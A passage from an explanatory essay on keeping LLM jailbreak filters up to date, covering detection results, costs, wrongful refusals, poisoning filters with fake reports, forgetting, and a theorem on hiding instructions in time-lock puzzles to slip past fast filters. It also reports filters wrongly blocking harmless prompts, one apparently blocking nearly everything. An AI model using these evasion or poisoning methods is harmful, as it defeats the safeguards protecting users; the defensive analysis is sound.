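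Starting with empty collections and using this feedback alone, the system raised its detection of harmful prompts from 3% to 80% after about 90 attacks. It worked best on jailbreaks that reuse the same text and much less well on those that a language model rewords at every attempt. A list of phrases has the same weakness. With its collections filled, the system caught 93.9% of attacks on one model, compared with 72.0% for the best rival. But the collections came from public datasets and papers, and the attacks in the test were well known, so the result is probably a better guide to how the system handles old attacks than new ones.

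It is also slow and expensive. A harmless request has to pass both checks, which takes about ten seconds and costs around $0.009. For the service with 10 million requests a day, that would be $90,000 a day. The system also blocked 1.6% of harmless prompts in its test, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. At that rate, the same service would wrongly refuse about 160,000 requests a day.

The automatic feedback also misses some jailbreaks. In a test limited to jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, 13.7% got past the first check, and the second check caught only about one in six of those. The system learned nothing from the rest, so user reports remain necessary however good the automatic feedback is.

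### Poisoned reports

If a filter learns from user reports, people can corrupt it with false ones. For example, someone who wants a bank's chatbot to stop answering questions about a rival's credit card could submit dozens of fake reports that describe these questions as a jailbreak. If nobody checks the reports, the filter will learn to block the questions. An attacker could also submit real jailbreaks labelled as harmless so that the filter learns to allow them.

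Sangfor deliberately keeps a person at the start of each update to prevent this. The company also searches its traffic automatically for new harmful subjects, and that search needs a person even more. It measures how different a message is from the ten most similar training examples:

s(x) = average of (1 − cos(x, xᵢ)) over the ten nearest examples

Staff see a group of messages when at least 30 similar messages each score higher than 99% of the training data. Even if nothing new were happening, about 1% of ordinary traffic could exceed that threshold, which would be 100,000 messages a day out of 10 million. Some of those will form groups by chance or because of a news event. An attacker could also create a group by sending 30 similar messages that score high enough. Staff then have to decide whether each group is a threat, a harmless new topic or noise.

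GuardrailAgent has no such check. It chooses datasets partly by popularity, which an attacker can fake. Chang and colleagues tested whether attackers could manipulate the filter through the prompt or evade it by rewording, but those tests do not cover a poisoned dataset.

An easier safeguard is to test every proposed update on a fixed set of harmless prompts that outsiders can't add to. If the set includes questions about credit cards, an update that blocks them would fail immediately. Operators should also limit how much one account or website can contribute to a single update.

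### Forgetting old threats

Adding an entry to a pattern list leaves the others unchanged, but training a filter on a new threat can make it worse at detecting earlier ones. Sangfor avoids this by training each version from the same starting model on all the examples it has kept, old and new. After six updates, the filter's F1 on the first threat was 96.2%, compared with 96.7% right after the first update. Its scores on the six general safety tests also changed little, and most rose slightly.

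The five-point rule compares each version only with the one before, so a filter could lose four points on an old threat in every update and still pass. The operator should also compare each version with the best earlier result.

Yang and colleagues instead adjust a small part of the existing filter, which is faster. They report an F1 of 85% on ordinary prompts after this update and 80% after retraining the whole filter, and conclude that the smaller update preserves more of what the filter had already learned.

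The 80% may mean something worse than forgetting. The test had 640 harmful prompts and 314 harmless ones. If F1 treats harmful prompts as the thing to detect, a filter that blocked all 954 would score

2 × 0.671 × 1 / (0.671 + 1) = 80.3%

The fully retrained filter scored between 80.0% and 80.1% after every attack, and it caught every jailbreak. It may have learned to block nearly everything because its updates contained only harmful prompts. An operator who reported wrong blocks and misses separately would have noticed this immediately.

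In the same study, the researchers updated one filter for each of the ten attacks in turn, and it caught every test prompt. But they tested each attack right after updating the filter for it, so the result doesn't show whether the filter still caught the first attack after the tenth update.

### Threats that look ordinary

AdaptiveGuard learns only from prompts that look unusual, and a false medical claim can look like any other sentence. When Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on Sangfor's threats, it flagged no examples of either kind of false claim as unusual, so it never updated itself in response to them. For the other four kinds of threat, it flagged only 20% to 60% of the examples.

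Sangfor's search compares meanings, so it can detect a new subject expressed in plain language. It would still miss a harmful request on a subject the filter already covers well. In practice, Sangfor learns about most new subjects from its customers, who know what their chatbots should refuse.

A filter that labels its own training data has a similar problem, as *JailbreaksOverTime* showed with weekly retraining. Automation can apply what somebody has noticed to thousands of similar cases, but it is much worse at detecting something new.

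### A limit that updates can't remove

Even a filter that learned from every report would have gaps if it were much weaker than the model it protects. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proves this for filters that read prompts.

The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. In the classic version, the solver must square a number t times in a row, dividing by a large number N after each squaring and keeping only the remainder. As far as anyone knows, extra computers don't help, because each step needs the result of the one before. The puzzle's maker knows the prime factors of N and can use them to take a shortcut.

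An attacker can hide a harmful instruction in such a puzzle and encode the puzzle in the wording of an innocent-looking prompt. A model with enough time can recover the puzzle from the wording, solve it and follow the instruction. A filter that has to answer much sooner cannot distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one. Retraining the filter every day does not change this as long as the filter remains that much faster than the model.

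The result depends on several assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles and certain other basic tools of cryptography exist. Most cryptographers believe this, but nobody has proved it.
- The filter runs much faster than the model and cannot see inside it.
- Harmless prompts vary enough to hide a puzzle in the choice of words.
- The model is one that recovers and solves such puzzles. The theorem proves that a model like this can exist, and makes no claim that every model is like this.

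The last assumption limits how far the theorem applies to current products. An operator can't use it to estimate how many attacks will get through, and most real jailbreaks are far simpler. But the theorem does rule out a guarantee that one small, fast filter will protect every possible model.

A second theorem covers filters that read answers, including those with more computing time than the model. It applies only when the harm in an answer is very hard to recognise, as in a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. Ball and colleagues note that where harm is easy to recognise, a filter for answers is easy to build. That supports checking both prompts and answers for content such as weapon instructions.

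Their conclusion that filters outside the model cannot make it safe is therefore right about guarantees but too strong as practical advice, because a filter that stops 99% of attacks is still worth having. The theorems also don't apply to a filter that reads the model's internal activity, as Anthropic's does.

### When to write an entry by hand

A hand-written entry is still the fastest response to a new jailbreak that people copy word for word. Suppose people use such a jailbreak 1,000 times a day and retraining takes 20 hours. About 830 attempts will reach the model before retraining finishes. If an editor spends half an hour writing a pattern that catches 70% of attempts, the pattern will stop about 570 of them. It can be crude, because it only has to last until the next day.

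The editor should still test such an entry before release, give it an expiry date and retire it once the retrained filter catches the same prompts.

Exact items such as the hash of a dangerous manual, the address of a known malicious website or the name of a fake software package also suit a list better than a trained model. A trained filter might recognise these items but stop doing so after its next update, whereas a list entry will keep working until somebody removes it.

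Finally, some blocks need an explanation. If a court orders a company to stop its chatbot from repeating a particular false statement about a named person, the company has to show what it blocked and since when. A list entry with a date and a reason provides that record. The entry will miss paraphrases, so the company may also need a classifier, but the classifier can't replace the record.
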